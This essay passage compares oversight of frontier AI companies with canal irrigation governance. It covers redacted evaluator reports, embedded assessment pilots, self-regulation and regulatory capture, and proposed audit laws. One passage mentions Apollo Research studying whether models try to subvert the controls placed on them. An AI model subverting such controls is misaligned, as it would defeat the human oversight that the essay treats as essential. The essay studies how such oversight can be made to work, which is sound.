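Tail-end farmers know when their fields are dry, but members of the public cannot tell whether an AI company skipped a test, so they depend on what evaluators are allowed to publish. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. The report states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers.

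METR was free to share its main conclusions, disclose that material had been redacted, and say whether its findings depended on that material. This is like a canal gauge record with some readings missing and a note saying how many. Readers know that something is missing but still have to trust METR about what it is.

Access to a company's private reports can help outsiders correct a misleading public figure. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions of a report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.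 Without access to the private version, nobody outside the company would have known how close the number was to two.

OpenAI has agreed to trials with four evaluators. Under the terms described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they can publish independently within an agreed scope, but the company can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month trial in which six people from Apollo will study whether models try to subvert the controls on them. They may explain publicly what limits OpenAI placed on their work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week trial. A shorter stay reduces the time the company has to win over the evaluators, but also the time they have to find anything.

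Staff may be the public's best source of information about AI firms, as engineers and contractors were for Wade. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) mention reporting that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. The public learned this from journalists. Evaluators who can talk to staff in private could check such claims, as long as the company cannot find out who spoke.

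Evidence would be more useful if outsiders had some formal way to act on it. Under the six companies' pledge, each company aims to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance, but nobody represents the people who might be harmed. The closest equivalent to a seat for tail-end farmers would be a public advocate with the right to see the redacted evidence and demand an answer from the regulator. The advocate would need to be someone the companies had no power to choose.

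### Self-regulation, and what "regulatory capture" means

CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, thought fear of AI was "becoming a panic". The case for leaving safety to the companies is better than it may sound, because they know their models best and can change a safeguard in days, while a government might take years to change a rule. They also have reason to avoid a disaster that would ruin their reputation.

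However, the farmers who successfully ran Nepal's canals stood to lose their own crops if the canal failed. AI companies that agree rules among themselves leave out most of the people who would be harmed if those rules failed. They are more like a farmer organisation whose members all come from the head-end of the canal. Punjab's landowners captured even organisations in which tail-end farmers could vote.

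Companies can also deliver less than they voluntarily promise. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers access like an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the actual trial much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the trial because nobody had forced OpenAI to do anything, but thought it fell short of Altman's promise. He observed that OpenAI presented the trial as fulfilling its White House commitments and didn't mention Altman's promise.

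Several companies now say they want binding limits. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a law that would require risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside companies, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help develop the next one. VandeHei and Allen quote his view that only a law can ensure every company complies. Like Wade's farmers, each company might hold back if it could be sure the others would, but one that slows down alone may just lose its lead.

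Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that giants can afford but start-ups cannot. This respectable worry goes back at least to 1971, when the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation to limit competition. It differs from the worry that a regulator will go easy on the companies it oversees, because even strict and honest enforcement of a costly rule could protect the largest companies from competitors.

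Sacks's objection applies more to the audits than to the waiting period or the government's power to block training runs. If an audit costs 10 million dollars (an invented figure), a company with revenue of 10 billion would spend a thousandth of its revenue on it, while a start-up with revenue of 20 million would spend half. If the law applied only to the most capable models, the other two measures would fall mainly on the leading companies, and it is hard to see how they would protect those companies from competition. Congress could exempt small developers from the audits too, though AI safety advocates point out that small models can be dangerous, especially when users can download and modify them.

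An AI firm's request for regulation doesn't prove whether it is acting in good faith. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thought regulation was necessary but warned against letting Anthropic and OpenAI design it. That seems right even if both firms are sincere, because they may misjudge what others need, just as head-end farmers who want fair shares may misjudge what the tail needs.

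### Where the comparison fails

A canal department deals with thousands of farmers, but only a handful of companies build frontier models. The companies are therefore easier to watch, since one newspaper could follow them all. They can also organise more easily to lobby, and an evaluator that offends one of them may lose a large share of its potential clients. Assigning evaluators to companies at random would give less protection than random assignment did in Gujarat, because the few companies and evaluators would soon all know each other.

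A reform would also be very hard to test. Suppose a government chose three of six companies at random to get a new kind of auditor, and all three then had better safety records than the other three. That is the clearest result six companies could produce, but it would happen by chance once in every $\binom{6}{3} = 20$ trials. A study of hundreds of canals could detect far smaller effects.

Harm from AI is also harder to measure than water. Canals have an authorised flow, but nobody has fixed an authorised level of risk from AI, and companies write many of their own thresholds. METR and Anthropic could agree that a risk was low and still disagree about whether a threshold had been crossed. Farmers can see every season whether a canal has run dry, but a catastrophe from AI might happen only once, so a regulator could look successful for years while doing nothing useful.

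The other large difference is how much expertise oversight requires. A farmer needs no engineering training to see that no water has come, whereas an AI regulator may need the company's own staff to explain the company's results. METR had a great deal of private data and still found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Hiring better experts would help, though many of them will have worked for the companies or hope to.

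The corruption Wade described depended on people collecting money and passing it on. Most influence over AI policy needs no such payments, so a reform that stopped bribery might have almost no effect on it.

### Who should do the checking?

The main case for state regulation is that only a government can compel every company to comply. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that such regulation is feasible because independent auditors could verify limits on how companies develop and deploy frontier models. Madhya Pradesh also suggests that a public body can improve quickly when its leaders want results. But the state's progress depended on two men, and an AI regulator whose strictness depended on one president would be just as fragile.

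Independent evaluators have more expertise than most governments and fewer commercial interests than the companies, and METR has already published findings Anthropic might have preferred to avoid. But evaluators cannot stop a release. Under present agreements they also work by invitation, so they are most independent on questions the company is willing to have them ask.

Governments could combine the two in a law that gives qualified evaluators a right of access, requires the companies to pay into a common fund, and lets a public body assign the evaluators and order repeat tests. The regulator would have to publish its response to each report. Evidence from Gujarat supports the parts about payment, assignment and repeat tests, though it concerns factory chimneys rather than AI. There is no comparable evidence on the right of access or the duty to respond.

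Such a law would still work only if someone were willing to act on a bad report. The Gujarat researchers thought the dirtiest plants cut their pollution most because the board did punish extreme violations, so accurate readings put those plants at risk of punishment. If a company expected a politician to overrule the regulator, honest auditors might change its reports without changing its behavior.
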